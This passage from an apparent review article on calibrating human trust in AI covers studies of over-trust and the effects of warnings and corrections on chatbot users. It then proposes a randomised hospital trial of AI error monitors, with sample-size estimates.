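The system can also record over-trust before a participant has seen the flawed answer. In one session, a participant without legal training had an estimated trust of 0.876 when the observer inserted a flaw that lowered M to 0.492, and the system recorded severe over-trust. After the participant read the flawed answer, their estimated trust fell to 0.650.

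Warnings alone had little effect, leaving the estimate of the user's trust unchanged on 21 of 26 steps with over-trust. Corrections to the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between the user's estimated trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust. They did this by improving the answer, which raised the trustworthiness estimate, rather than by making the user more careful. The user's trust also rose in three of the six cases.

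Ding and colleagues describe their study as a test of the software and do not claim that it improves decisions. They conclude that the starting value should reflect performance on the task at hand, and that a single number for each side discards too much information. One user may find the chatbot's reasoning sound but its sources weak, and a lawyer needs to know which of the two to check. Okamura and Yamada ask a simpler question, whether the person or the machine would do better right now, which is closer to the choice an operator faces.

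### A trial at realistic failure rates

Few of these experiments tested professionals. The ones that did lasted a few hours at most and showed unusual cases far more often than they would occur at work, so they can't show whether staff still respond to warnings after six months in which most were false. To find out, a hospital or screening programme would need to test the signal in ordinary practice, with errors that occur naturally and a threshold fixed beforehand. It could randomly assign staff to work with no signal, with warnings only, or with warnings and endorsements. A second comparison could give some staff a sensitive monitor with many false alarms and others a monitor that warns less often.

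Researchers would have to report results for flagged and unflagged errors separately, because a monitor that usually warns people of errors may make them less careful when it gives no warning. Suppose a monitor flags half of a system's errors. If hospital staff then catch 50% of the flagged errors, up from 30%, but only 10% of the unflagged ones, down from 30%, they still catch 30% of all errors, the same as before.

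This doubles the size of the trial, from the 93 wrong outputs per group estimated earlier to about 186. If 1% of outputs are wrong, each group has to process 18,600 outputs, so three groups need about 56,000 in total. The Swedish breast screening trial was almost twice that size.

The researchers should also have staff judge a random sample of cases without any AI. If Zhang and colleagues are right, warnings will improve decisions only where staff alone do better than the AI, and the researchers could use the sample to identify those cases. Where staff do no better, they would need to respond to a warning with something other than their own judgement, such as another test or a second reader.
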